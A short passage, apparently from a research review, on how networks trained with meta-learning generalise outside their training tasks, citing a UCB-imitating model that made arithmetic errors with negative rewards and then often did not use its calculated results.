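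A deployed network may face tasks that had no weight in training. Ortega and colleagues consider it an open question how to design training tasks so that the resulting strategy also works outside them. Chen and colleagues observed a failure outside the training tasks in the model that imitated UCB calculations. A version trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 made frequent arithmetic errors when given negative rewards, and then often did not use the results of its calculations.
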